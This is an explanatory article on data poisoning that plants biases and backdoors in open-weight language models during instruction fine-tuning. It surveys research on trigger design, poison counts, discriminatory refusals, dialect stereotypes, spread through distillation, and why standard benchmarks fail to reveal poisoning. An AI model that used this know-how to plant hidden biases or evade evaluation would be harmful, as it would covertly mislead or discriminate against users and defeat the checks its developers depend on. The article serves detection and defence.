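# Detecting and defending against data poisoning that biases open-weight language models during instruction fine-tuning

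## What is bias-inducing data poisoning, and how does it enter an open-weight model?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model in which the attacker tampers with some of its training examples, but not with the model itself. Bias-inducing poisoning aims to make a language model systematically favour or disfavour a group, an entity or a viewpoint. For example, the model might praise one country, work one brand into its recipes, or describe people who write in a certain dialect as lazy. It otherwise summarises, translates and answers exam questions about as well as an unpoisoned model, whereas early poisoning attacks on image classifiers often just made the classifier worse.

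### Instruction fine-tuning

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Pre-training on a huge body of writing gives it knowledge and fluency but leaves it poor at following instructions. Developers therefore train it further on pairs, each consisting of an instruction (a request to summarise an article, say, with the article attached) and a response of the kind they want. This stage is instruction fine-tuning. For a prompt $p$ and a response $r$, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, give the loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, in essentially this form:

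$$\ell(f,p,r) = -\sum_{i=1}^{|r|} \log f(r_i \mid p, r_{<i})$$

Here $f(r_i \mid p, r_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to the $i$-th token of the response (a token is a word or a piece of one), given the prompt and the response so far. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the sum. The sum includes only response tokens.

Poisoning requires no change to this formula. The formula penalises every response token in the same way, so if an answer about holidays names a particular airline, training makes that name more probable along with the useful advice, both for that prompt and, by generalisation, for similar ones. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu et al., 2023) points out that around 10,000 conversations can produce a good assistant, and that the same sample efficiency lets a modest number of corrupted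 examples change how it behaves.

Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, which takes a great deal of memory. Many people use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and train only a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k},\quad r \ll \min(d,k)$$

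The matrices $B$ and $A$ are small because the rank $r$ is small. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288, so a square matrix of that width has about 151 million entries, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 4 have about 98,000 between them. Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores a fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. People can share this file, called an adapter, by itself, or add $BA$ to $W_0$ and publish the result as an ordinary set of weights.

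A LoRA adapter is small, but it has plenty of room for a hidden bias. In the experiments of Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction datasets, provided that it covered all the model's layers and that the batches (the groups of examples behind each update) were not too large. It fell behind when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. Chaudhari and colleagues planted their biases with LoRA, then repeated the attack with full fine-tuning to check that LoRA was not the cause. The choice of method may matter more to a defender who inspects the weights. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure, so a weight-based detector that works on one kind of model needs a separate test on the other.

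### What open weights change

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, though its training data often stays private. This openness mostly helps defenders, who can inspect the weights, query the model without limit and retrain it. A closed service doesn't have to allow any of these.

Open-weight models are hard to recall after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. When outside evaluators found the April 2025 update of GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. If someone discovers a bias after an open release, it stays in every copy whose owner does not hear about it or does not act. No central operator monitors the outputs, and users can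 switch off any filters shipped with the weights.

Open-weight models also tend to involve more parties. For example, one company may train the base model, a second may fine-tune it on data from a third, and someone else may merge in an adapter and upload the result under a new name. Casper and colleagues note that such chains make it easier for a single actor to introduce harmful behaviour, including backdoors, and harder to determine who is accountable.

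### What switches a planted bias on

Suppose an attacker wants a model to recommend Haldens, an imaginary biscuit maker. Most attackers do not want such a bias to appear in every response, so they tie it to an activation condition, which is whatever makes the bias appear. A planted behaviour that appears only under its activation condition is called a backdoor.

- **A fixed word.** The model recommends Haldens only if the prompt contains the word "marmalade". A specific word or string of this sort is a trigger.
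- **A topic.** The recommendation appears whenever the user asks about picnics, in whatever words.
- **A type of task.** It appears whenever the user asks for a poem, even a poem about the sea. This is task-level poisoning.
- **Nothing in particular.** The bias is always on, and Haldens turns up in any answer with room for a biscuit.

The condition that activates the bias determines who is harmed and what a defender can look for. If the condition is a rare trigger word, the bias mostly appears when someone who knows the word uses it. If it is a topic or task, the bias affects ordinary users making ordinary requests, and defenders have no specific string to search for. An always-on bias affects the most people and is the easiest to notice, because any decent sample of outputs will contain it.

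Real attacks do not always fit these categories. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) concerns stereotypes that appear in response to a style of language rather than a word or topic. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, suggest thinking of triggers in general as "a class of conditional patterns". That seems right, but the broader the class, the less reliable a tool that searches for strings is likely to be.

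### Three papers from 2023

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models to treat an arbitrary trigger phrase, "James Bond", as positive. They fine-tuned the models on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets, five of which contained poisoned examples, and then tested them on thirteen classification tasks the models had never seen, using negative texts that mentioned James Bond. Models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters (weights) labelled nearly all of these texts positive, while their accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change. This took about a hundred poisoned examples, or about 2% of the roughly 5,000 in the training pool. Larger models were not safer. With a hundred poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as one with 770 million.

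Wan and colleagues also distinguished two types of poisoned examples. Dirty-label examples have wrong answers, such as a hostile review marked positive, so a careful reader can catch them. Clean-label examples have correct answers and poison the model through the choice of text. The paper's main result used dirty-label examples.

Shu and colleagues used no trigger phrase and required every poisoned response to be coherent and to answer its instruction. They poisoned between 1% and 10% of a 52,000-example dataset to make models mention McDonald's, then tested the models on about 15,000 instructions that people had written for a different dataset. The models mentioned McDonald's more often as the share of poisoned examples rose, and within the model family they mainly used, larger models were more susceptible. When asked for Sweden's most famous companies, one poisoned model listed McDonald's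 first. The same method also produced over-refusal, where the model turns down harmless questions with a plausible excuse, although this doesn't bias the model for or against anyone.

*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) introduced the use of a topic as the activation condition. The poisoned model answers as if the user had added a sentence such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively", but only when the prompt concerns Joe Biden. The target was Alpaca, a version of Meta's Llama fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Poisoning 52 examples, 0.1% of the data, raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 40%. Half as many poisoned examples raised it to 26%. Beyond 1% of the data the effect levelled off, probably because some questions, such as which president Biden served under as vice president, are hard to answer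 negatively.

Yan and colleagues also tested Shu and colleagues' method, which spread the poison over random instructions, on the same model with the same amount of poison, 1%. It produced 10.5% negative answers about Biden, compared with 44.5% when the poison was concentrated on the topic. A narrow condition therefore both hides the bias and makes it stronger for the same number of examples, so an attacker who wants a particular bias on one subject has little reason to choose a broader condition.

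Later work has moved further from visible triggers. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses task types instead. In covert poisoning, statistical patterns across the dataset carry the bias, and no single example mentions it.

### Measuring a planted bias

The poison rate is the number of poisoned examples divided by the total number of fine-tuning examples. Both the count and the rate are worth knowing because they can give quite different impressions, as with the hundred poisoned examples used by Wan and colleagues and the 52 used by Yan and colleagues.

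For the effect on the model, let $S(x)$ be 1 if the response to prompt $x$ shows the planted behaviour and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{attack success rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim T_{\text{on}}}[S(x)], \qquad \text{spillover rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim T_{\text{off}}}[S(x)]$$

where $T_{\text{on}}$ is a distribution of prompts that meet the activation condition and $T_{\text{off}}$ one of prompts that do not. A stealthy attacker wants the first near 1 and the second near 0. Chaudhari and colleagues use the name adversarial response rate for the first.

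The measured rate depends heavily on how $S$ is defined. A text search is almost enough to detect a brand name, though Chaudhari and colleagues had to discard cases where the user had asked about the company. Deciding whether an answer is "negative about Joe Biden" takes judgement. Yan and colleagues used ChatGPT for this, so their results also depend on ChatGPT's judgements. Measured spillover depends just as much on the choice of $T_{\text{off}}$. Yan and colleagues tested for it with requests of the same type about neighbouring subjects. Their other main attack trained the model to add a stray print statement to Python programs. The statement appeared in 39.6% of Python answers and 3.0% of Java answers. A test using unrelated requests, such as cooking questions, would presumably have found no spillover.

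Models also absorb bias from ordinary text. Before poisoning, 82.5% of Alpaca's answers about Joe Biden were positive, as were 82.0% of those about OpenAI and 35.5% of those about abortion. Poisoning in the positive direction raised these figures to 93.0%, 97.0% and 73.0%, so it accounts for only about ten points of the 93.0% for Biden. Bias planted by poisoning reads the same as bias absorbed from ordinary text, so a user who notices that a model favors a politician cannot tell from that alone whether the model was poisoned.

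A fine-tuned model can be compared with its base model, which is the model before the fine-tuning under examination, or with a clean control model, which is the same base model fine-tuned in the same way on unpoisoned data. The clean control is the better comparison because harmless fine-tuning also shifts opinions. Yan and colleagues added a stricter control, a model trained on the same Biden-related instructions with ordinary answers. It was negative 0.5% of the time, against 44.5% for the poisoned model, so the extra attention to the topic did not cause the bias.

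None of these numbers comes from a capability benchmark, which is a standard test of knowledge or skill scored by correct answers. Examples include MMLU (academic subjects), ARC (science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Shu and colleagues state that their attacker does not aim to lower such scores.

A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags by mistake. When poison is rare, even a low false positive rate can make most flags wrong. For example, if 52 of 52,000 examples are poisoned, a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of the poison with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 47 poisoned examples and about 519 clean ones, so roughly eleven in twelve flags would be wrong. That may be tolerable when filtering a dataset, since discarding 1% of the data does little harm. But when the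 detector flags entire models, a false positive means rejecting somebody's honest work.

### How the poison gets in, and who can see it

Studies of this attack mostly assume an attacker who can add training examples but cannot control the weights, the training algorithm or what users type. Such an attacker has limited power but many ways to add examples. Yan and colleagues suggest that the attacker could publish a poisoned dataset and promote it until a developer adopts it, or work for the annotation service that a developer hires. Wan and colleagues point to data from users, since companies train on what customers submit and academic collections accept contributions from anyone. Chaudhari and colleagues consider contractors the realistic entry point, because thousands of them write examples remotely with little supervision, and one who is caught can defend a slanted answer as a creative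 choice.

Poison can also reach a model through distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". Chaudhari and colleagues put 25 poisoned examples among a teacher's 10,000 training examples, and the teacher then inserted advertising for a fictitious company into 69.4% of its review summaries. The student did so in 76.9% of its own, although it never saw the attacker's examples. Anyone who builds a dataset from another model's answers therefore also relies on that model's training data being clean.

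What a defender can do depends on their position in the supply chain. The **dataset curator** has the instruction and response pairs, and perhaps a record of who supplied them, but no model trained on them. The curator can stop an attack before it does any harm, but has to detect it without seeing its effect on a model.

The **fine-tuner** can inspect more than anyone else: the data, the training run as it happens, and the weights before and after. A fine-tuner can also remove suspicious examples, retrain and compare the results, but cannot assume that the base model is clean. If somebody poisoned it earlier, the new data may be clean and comparing the fine-tuned model with the base will not reveal the poisoning.

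The **downloader** has the finished weights and perhaps the base model, but no training data and no clean control model. This is white-box access, which covers weights and internal activations as well as outputs. Many audits use only black-box access, which covers outputs and token probabilities. (Li and colleagues use "black-box" only for access to the text of the answers and call access to probabilities "gray-box".) *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents an audit designed for roughly the downloader's position. The auditor can query the fine-tuned model and its base, but doesn't know which task the attacker chose or what content to look for. Having the base model helps a great deal, because any difference between the two models must come from the fine-tuning. But most of that difference is intended, and the downloader has to find a planted bias within it.

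## How few poisoned examples are enough, and what kinds of bias have been planted?

Ten poisoned examples can be enough to plant a bias in a model. In the *PoisonForge* benchmark, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 12 open-weight models from five families, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The clean examples came from 20 ordinary tasks, 50 from each. The poisoned ones all came from one other task, such as writing a poem from a title, and every response included a planted word: a year, an animal, a country or a pop singer. These words are harmless stand-ins for a brand or a political party, which an attacker could plant in the same way.

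Sun and colleagues then gave each model 500 new prompts for the target task and 500 from 50 tasks outside the training set, and searched the outputs for the planted word. They tried 16 versions of the attack on each model. On poems, the attack success rate averaged 38.8% over all models and versions. With the most effective version for each model, the rate exceeded 70% on 11 of the 12 models. Qwen-3-8B had the highest rate, 91.5%, and Mistral-7B the lowest, 57.1%. The spillover rate averaged 0.47% and never exceeded 6.6%, and benchmark scores barely changed.

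An attacker who picked a version at random would have a success rate closer to 39% than to 70%, but attackers need not pick at random. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether an attack's success would be high, medium or low from its design and the size of the model. The classifier was right 71.2% of the time on models that were not in its training data.

The benchmark probably makes the attack look somewhat easier than it would be in practice. Only 1% of the dataset was poisoned, but that included every poem, and a real dataset would often contain some ordinary poems that counteract the poisoned ones. The searches for planted words may also overcount, because "birds" turns up in plenty of poems without any poisoning, although unpoisoned models never produced the planted words on the ordinary tasks.

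### What makes the attack stronger or weaker

When the attacker planted one fixed word, mentioning it five times in each poisoned response gave an average success rate of 57.7%, compared with 26.0% for a single mention. Repetition is also what a human reader would be most likely to notice, so it makes the attack less stealthy.

Long responses were harder to poison. With one mention of the word, the success rate fell from 33.7% for responses of 100 words to 26.0% for 500 words and 11.4% for 1,000. To test whether this was only because long poems are harder to write, Sun and colleagues kept the task and length the same and changed only where the word appeared in the response. At 1,000 words, the word's position alone changed the success rate by a factor of three to four. Dilution is the better explanation, because one word is a tiny part of what the model learns from a long response, and its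 position affects how much the model learns from it.

An attacker can also plant a category rather than a single word. When the category was years, the ten poisoned poems contained only seven different years, but the models used 39 on average, 82% of which had never appeared in the poison. A defender who lists suspicious words from the training data may therefore cover only a small part of what the model has learned to insert. Planting years as a category also had a higher success rate (77.9%) than planting the single year 1997 (64.5%). For male pop singers, the success rate was only 12.7%, and the models mostly repeated the two or three names they had seen.

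Success also depended on the task, averaging 22.0% when the model had to expand a short summary into a story and 12.3% when it had to write a story around given facts. A prompt that determines more of the answer leaves less room for a planted word. Sun and colleagues also tried 20 poisoned examples instead of 10 on the given-facts task, using one model. Success rose in seven of eight versions, in one case from 4.8% to 28.6%.

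Attacks in this benchmark had an average success rate of 43.1% against LoRA and 4.7% against full fine-tuning across three models. Sun and colleagues suggest that the poison keeps more of its influence under LoRA because the update is confined to a small subspace. But their full fine-tuning runs also used a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times lower, and attacks need more poisoned examples at lower learning rates. Defenders therefore can't count on full fine-tuning for protection.

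### Are larger models easier to poison?

Sun and colleagues found that model size had no consistent effect on attack success. After they controlled for the other factors, the rank correlation between size and success across 864 combinations of model, task and attack was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, found instead that larger models learned more of a planted political bias. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples of which up to 2% were harmful. For political bias, one of the three threats they tested, the harmful examples were hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden in the style of a Fox News personality, and the rest were passages from books. The effect of model size was significant after five passes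 through the data, but not in the first three. After five passes, the coefficient on the logarithm of model size was 0.040, on a bias scale from −1 to 1. If the logarithm is natural, going from the smallest model to the largest adds about 0.15, which is a modest effect.

Gemma-2 was the one series in which larger models learned less of the political bias. Bowen and colleagues put the probability that this reversed trend is real above 99.9%. They suggest that Google's use of distillation in training may have caused it, or that the smallest Gemma-2 model is unusually vulnerable.

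The designs differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Bowen and colleagues compared models within each series, whereas Sun and colleagues sorted all their models into three size classes, and both models in the largest class were from Qwen-2. Differences between families can easily hide a modest effect of size in such a comparison. Sorting Sun and colleagues' poem results by family gives a different impression:

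| Family | Mean attack success rate, by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2 | 3B: 30.1%; 7B: 37.1%; 14B: 52.2%; 32B: 47.6% |
| Qwen-3 | 4B: 33.7%; 8B: 46.5% |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 3B: 41.6%; 8B: 43.8% |
| Gemma-2 | 2B: 38.4%; 9B: 35.8% |

Attack success mostly rises with model size, except in the Gemma-2 family, where it falls. Bowen and colleagues found the same exception. This is weak evidence because each family has so few models, but it makes the two papers look less contradictory.

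The studies also used different measures. Sun and colleagues checked only whether the planted word appeared. Bowen and colleagues multiplied how unfavourable an answer was by how specific and persuasive it was. A larger model may write a more persuasive answer with the same slant, so some of the effect of model size they found may reflect better writing.

Other evidence mostly suggests that size matters. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which poisons models that write out their reasoning, reports more success on larger models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried to make three sizes of Gemma-3 favour each of 30 public figures, and succeeded with more figures on larger models. Larger models are probably somewhat easier to bias, but the design of the attack matters more. Small models are still vulnerable, as Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion parameters, reached 72.9% in its worst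 case.

### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

If an attack's success depends on the share of examples that are poisoned, a developer can dilute the poison by adding clean data, and large datasets are safer. Dilution does not help if success depends on the number of poisoned examples, and a large dataset only makes them harder to find. Most experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities because they vary the amount of poison in a dataset of fixed size, so the number and the share rise together. In *Thought-Transfer*, for example, success goes from 0% to over 80% as the poison rate rises to 2%, which is consistent with either explanation.

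Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. In every model, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that produced gibberish after a trigger, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough for any model. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

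They found much the same in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, in datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. The formula they fitted to the results was

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples. Solving it for a success rate of 50% gives about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in one of 100,000. A hundred times as much data thus costs the attacker about three more examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit their data about as well, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the flatness of the relationship is clear.

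The number needed depends on the training setup, however. When Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to switch to German after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90 as they reduced the learning rate by a factor of 16. The order of the data also mattered, since enough clean data brought the success rate close to zero if all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning.

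Draganov and colleagues tested covert poisoning by instructing a model to love a certain entity, such as Catholicism, and to answer briefly. They then removed every answer that visibly referred to the entity. Models trained on the remaining answers still came to name it as their favourite. Doubling the number of poisoned examples made no difference when their share stayed at 40%, as 2,000 among 3,000 clean examples had the same effect as 4,000 among 6,000.

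A plausible explanation is that clean examples weaken a bias only if they contradict it. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, no clean example contained the trigger, so even 100,000 of them did not teach the model to ignore it. The covert preference in this experiment has no trigger, so every clean answer counteracts it by showing the model how to respond without the preference.

If that is right, the poison rate that matters is the share of poisoned examples among those that meet the activation condition. That share would be 100% for a rare trigger, and also for the poems in PoisonForge, where the training data contained no clean poems. Souly and colleagues tested only fixed triggers. Draganov and colleagues tested a topic, using a preference for Catholicism that appeared more often when the prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan, but they did not vary the number and the share of poisoned examples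 separately in that test. The idea therefore remains a guess for the kinds of bias that affect ordinary users most. Adding clean poems to the PoisonForge training data would be an easy way to test it.

The disagreement also matters less in practice because the two attacks need different amounts of poison. A trigger takes tens of examples, while the covert attack took thousands, and most of Draganov and colleagues' datasets consisted entirely of poison. A supplier who provides the whole dataset could mount the covert attack in that form, but an attacker who can only slip a few examples into somebody else's dataset could not.

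### Refusing some groups and insulting others

The planted words in PoisonForge are easy to count but don't hurt anyone. Other researchers have planted biases that would.

Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, trained models to refuse harmless requests that concern a chosen group. Refusals are natural cover for discrimination, since users are used to polite apologies from chatbots, and someone who gets one cannot see that other people's questions receive answers. To measure the bias, the paper uses the demographic parity difference, which is the gap between groups in how often they get a favourable outcome. Here the favourable outcome is an answer:

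$$\Delta_{DP} = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{other groups}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{targeted group})$$

The targets were men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. Bias is measured as the refusal rate for requests about the targets minus the refusal rate for other requests. A value of 0 means equal treatment, and 100% means that the model refuses every request about the targets and answers all others. At a poison rate of 12%, Llama-7B refused 87.75% of requests about the targets and 2.63% of other requests, a difference of about 85 percentage points.

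Smaller amounts of poison had smaller effects. In Llama-2-7B, the refusal rate for the targets was 4% at a poison rate of 0.1%, 14% at 0.5%, 40% at 1% and 68% at 2%. The paper describes 0.1% as enough to induce bias, but a 4% refusal rate is a weak bias. Narrower targets needed far less poison. When the researchers limited the refusals to one context, such as the Democratic Party's health policy, a poison rate of 0.2% produced 73% refusals. Yan and colleagues found the same pattern when they concentrated their poison on a single topic.

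Al Mamun and colleagues then built applications on the poisoned models, including a version of ChatDoctor, an open-source medical chatbot that asks patients for their ethnicity. They planted refusals for South Asian patients in an adapter, then trained it further on 10,000 real exchanges between doctors and patients. At a poison rate of 1%, the chatbot refused 23% of South Asian patients' questions and almost none of the same questions from other patients, a demographic parity difference of 23%. The further training had therefore not removed the bias. The test used only 100 questions, so the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

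In a résumé-screening tool, also with 1% of the training examples poisoned, the model rejected 27% of suitable candidates from Stanford University but 2% when the same résumés named a different university. Across nine other types of chat task, from career advice to marketing, the difference reached 38%.

These figures are for a stronger attacker than the one in PoisonForge. The attacker trains and publishes the adapter, and so controls the number of training passes. The main experiments used 100 passes, compared with six in PoisonForge. This attacker also does not need to keep the poison rate at 1%. The results are therefore good evidence of the danger of downloading a stranger's adapter, but weaker evidence of the danger of a few bad examples in a dataset.

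Poisoning can also plant stereotypes. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* describes an experiment with ten stereotypes of African Americans, such as "criminal". The researchers paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with toxic responses that expressed these stereotypes. They mixed the pairs into Dolly, a public instruction dataset, and used the data to fine-tune Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. To test the models, they wrote each prompt in both the dialect and Standard American English, and scored the toxicity of the responses with an automatic classifier.

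At a poison rate of 1%, or about 40 examples in the smaller of the two datasets, the smaller model's responses to the dialect became markedly more toxic, while its responses to the same content in Standard American English changed comparatively little. The effect was stronger in the larger model, but a comparison of two small models is weak evidence about the effect of size. In GPT-4o's assessment, the responses to the dialect portrayed people as aggressive, criminal or unintelligent. A developer who tested such a model only in standard English would probably miss most of this bias.

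### From teacher to student

A planted bias can grow in distillation. In an advertising experiment by Chaudhari and colleagues, its rate rose from 69.4% in the teacher to 76.9% in the student. In an untargeted version, meant to spread the bias to as many tasks as possible, the bias appeared roughly 6 to 29 times as often in the student's answers as in the teacher's on tasks new to both models. Such ratios can sound worse than they are, since a rise from 0.5% of answers to 10% is twentyfold. Still, a developer who found almost no bias when testing the teacher on unfamiliar tasks could end up with a student that shows it plainly.

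The planted biases included advertisements, links to phishing sites, slanted narratives and insecure code. The attack worked whether the student model was trained on the text of the teacher model's answers or on the probabilities the teacher assigned to each token.

The growth is fairly easy to explain, at least for the targeted attack. The teacher learned the bias from 25 examples, but the student trains on many more. If the teacher generates 1,000 review summaries for the student's training data, about 694 will contain the advertisement. The student's developer therefore has a better chance of noticing the bias than the teacher's developer had, if somebody reads a few of the summaries.

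## Why do standard benchmarks fail to show the attack?

Developers usually run a few capability benchmarks on a fine-tuned model before they release it. A planted bias tends to barely change those scores, and there are four explanations. Few test questions meet the condition that activates the bias, multiple-choice scoring ignores what the model writes, a biased answer can still be correct, and harmless fine-tuning moves the scores about as much as poisoning does. The evidence is stronger for some of these explanations than for others, and poisoned models' scores have changed noticeably on at least one standard benchmark.

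### Few test questions activate the bias

Let $\pi$ be the share of a benchmark's questions that meet the activation condition. Before poisoning, the model's accuracy is $a_{\text{on}}$ on those questions and $a_{\text{off}}$ on the rest. Suppose that poisoning lowers accuracy on the activating questions by $\delta$ and changes nothing else. The score then falls by

$$\big[(1-\pi)\,a_{\text{off}} + \pi\,a_{\text{on}}\big] - \big[(1-\pi)\,a_{\text{off}} + \pi\,(a_{\text{on}}-\delta)\big] = \pi\delta$$

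Since $\delta$ cannot exceed 1, the score cannot fall by more than $\pi$, however bad the bias is.

MMLU has 14,042 questions. Take a model that answers 68% of them correctly, and suppose that one question in 1,000 activates a bias that makes the model answer wrongly every time. That is 14 questions, of which the model would otherwise have answered nine or ten correctly. So $\delta$ is 0.68, and the score falls by 0.001 × 0.68, or 0.07 percentage points. The standard error of the score, which is roughly how much it would vary if the benchmark contained a different sample of similar questions, is

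$$\sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{14{,}042}} \approx 0.0039$$

or 0.39 points, more than five times the fall. Smaller benchmarks are noisier. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) works the same formula for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and gets a standard error of 4 points for a model that solves half of them. In practice the noise may be worse than the formula suggests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation reports are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied to the MMLU example, the true figure would be between 0.65 and 1 point.

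However, the standard error slightly overstates how hard the attack is to detect. A defender can give the poisoned model and a reference model the same questions and compare their answers question by question, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. This removes most of the noise that comes from which questions were sampled. If the two models differed only on the activating questions, nine or ten answers would change from right to wrong and none would change the other way, which would be very unlikely by chance.

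But fine-tuning changes many other answers too. Suppose it changes whether the answer is right on 5% of the questions, or about 700, with gains and losses equally likely. The gains and losses would typically differ by about 26 questions, so ten extra losses would go unnoticed. In a careful comparison, then, the side effects of training are the main reason the bias stays hidden.

$\pi$ depends on the activation condition. For a rare trigger word, it is practically zero. For a bias that appears only in poems, it is exactly zero, because MMLU contains no requests for poems. It can be larger when the condition is a topic, and then a breakdown by subject helps. MMLU covers 57 subjects with about 246 questions each on average. A bias that spoiled every answer in one average subject would lower the total by only 1.2 points, but it would reduce that subject's score to zero. A bias about a single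 politician, however, would affect only a small share of the questions in any subject.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cleanly tests this explanation, because its planted behaviour does make answers wrong. The models learn to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user when a trigger phrase comes first. They still answer about 88% of questions without the phrase correctly, as they would without the backdoor, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to notice anything.

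The argument cannot explain how a benchmark could miss an always-on bias. Every question activates such a bias, so $\pi$ is 1 and all of $\delta$ would show up in the score.

### Multiple-choice scoring ignores what the model writes

MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests. In HellaSwag, the model has to pick the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The scoring software usually compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers and takes the most probable one as the model's choice, so the model doesn't write any text.

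Some multiple-choice benchmarks compare only the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers. A model that recommends Haldens biscuits in every recipe can get a perfect score on geology questions, because the brand name is not a listed answer. Even a model that refuses to help a certain group of people may score no lower, because "Sorry, I can't help with that" is not a listed answer either.

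Benchmarks that let the model write freely can also miss the attack. In GSM8K the model writes out its working, but the score depends only on the final number. MT-Bench is closer to ordinary use because the model replies to open-ended requests over two turns, and another language model grades the replies from 1 to 10. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), four backdoored models scored close to their clean baselines on MT-Bench. The benchmark's requests did not activate the backdoor, and a model grading for helpfulness may well not lower the score for an unnecessary brand name.

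The scoring method explains only part of why standard benchmarks miss the attack. If the bias has a narrow activation condition, even a free-text benchmark misses it. The scoring method matters most for broad biases, which would be visible in almost any sample of the model's writing if someone checked it for slant.

### A biased answer can still be correct

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears. It then still gives a useful answer, but adds a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence. Even if every question in an exam contained the trigger ($\pi = 1$), the planted behaviour would give an examiner no reason to mark any answer wrong.

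Commercial and political biases often don't make a model's answers wrong. A travel plan that names one airline may still be a good plan. Usually no one fact about a politician is the correct one to put in the first paragraph, so a benchmark has no answer key to score against. Attackers have good reason to prefer these biases, since users would notice a model that kept getting things wrong.

Some planted biases do lower accuracy. Al Mamun and colleagues poisoned a résumé screener so that it rejected suitable candidates from a targeted university. An accuracy test on résumés could reveal such a bias if it included enough candidates from that university.

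### Harmless fine-tuning also moves scores

PoisonForge is the broadest test of whether poisoned models keep their benchmark scores. Sun and colleagues poisoned 12 models to insert "1997" into poems and compared each with its original on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge. This was one of the strongest of their 16 versions of the attack, and the only one they tested on these benchmarks. Over the 36 comparisons, the mean absolute change was 1.0 percentage point, and the largest was a 3.4-point improvement by Qwen-2-14B on ARC-Challenge. The poisoned model scored higher than the original in 17 comparisons.

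| Benchmark | Average change over 12 models (points) | Average size of change | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.4 | 0.6 | −1.4 | +0.5 |
| HellaSwag | −0.2 | 1.0 | −2.4 | +1.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | +0.9 | 1.5 | −2.0 | +3.4 |

The paper's conclusion gives the largest drop in benchmark scores as 1 point, but its table shows drops of up to 2.4 points. The main finding still holds, since nobody would reject a fine-tuned model over a drop of this size.

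Sun and colleagues attribute the changes to random fluctuation. That is plausible for ARC-Challenge. It has only 1,172 questions, so even a rise of 3.4 points is less than two standard errors of the difference between two scores. But HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so Gemma-2-9B's fall of 2.4 points there is about four standard errors, which is too large to explain by the chance selection of questions.

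Something in the fine-tuning must have caused that fall, but the experiment cannot show whether it was the poison, because Sun and colleagues compared each model with its original, not with a clean control model. Full fine-tuning on the same poisoned data raised Gemma-2-9B's HellaSwag score by 0.2 points, but it also planted far less of the bias, so this result does not rule out the poison as the cause.

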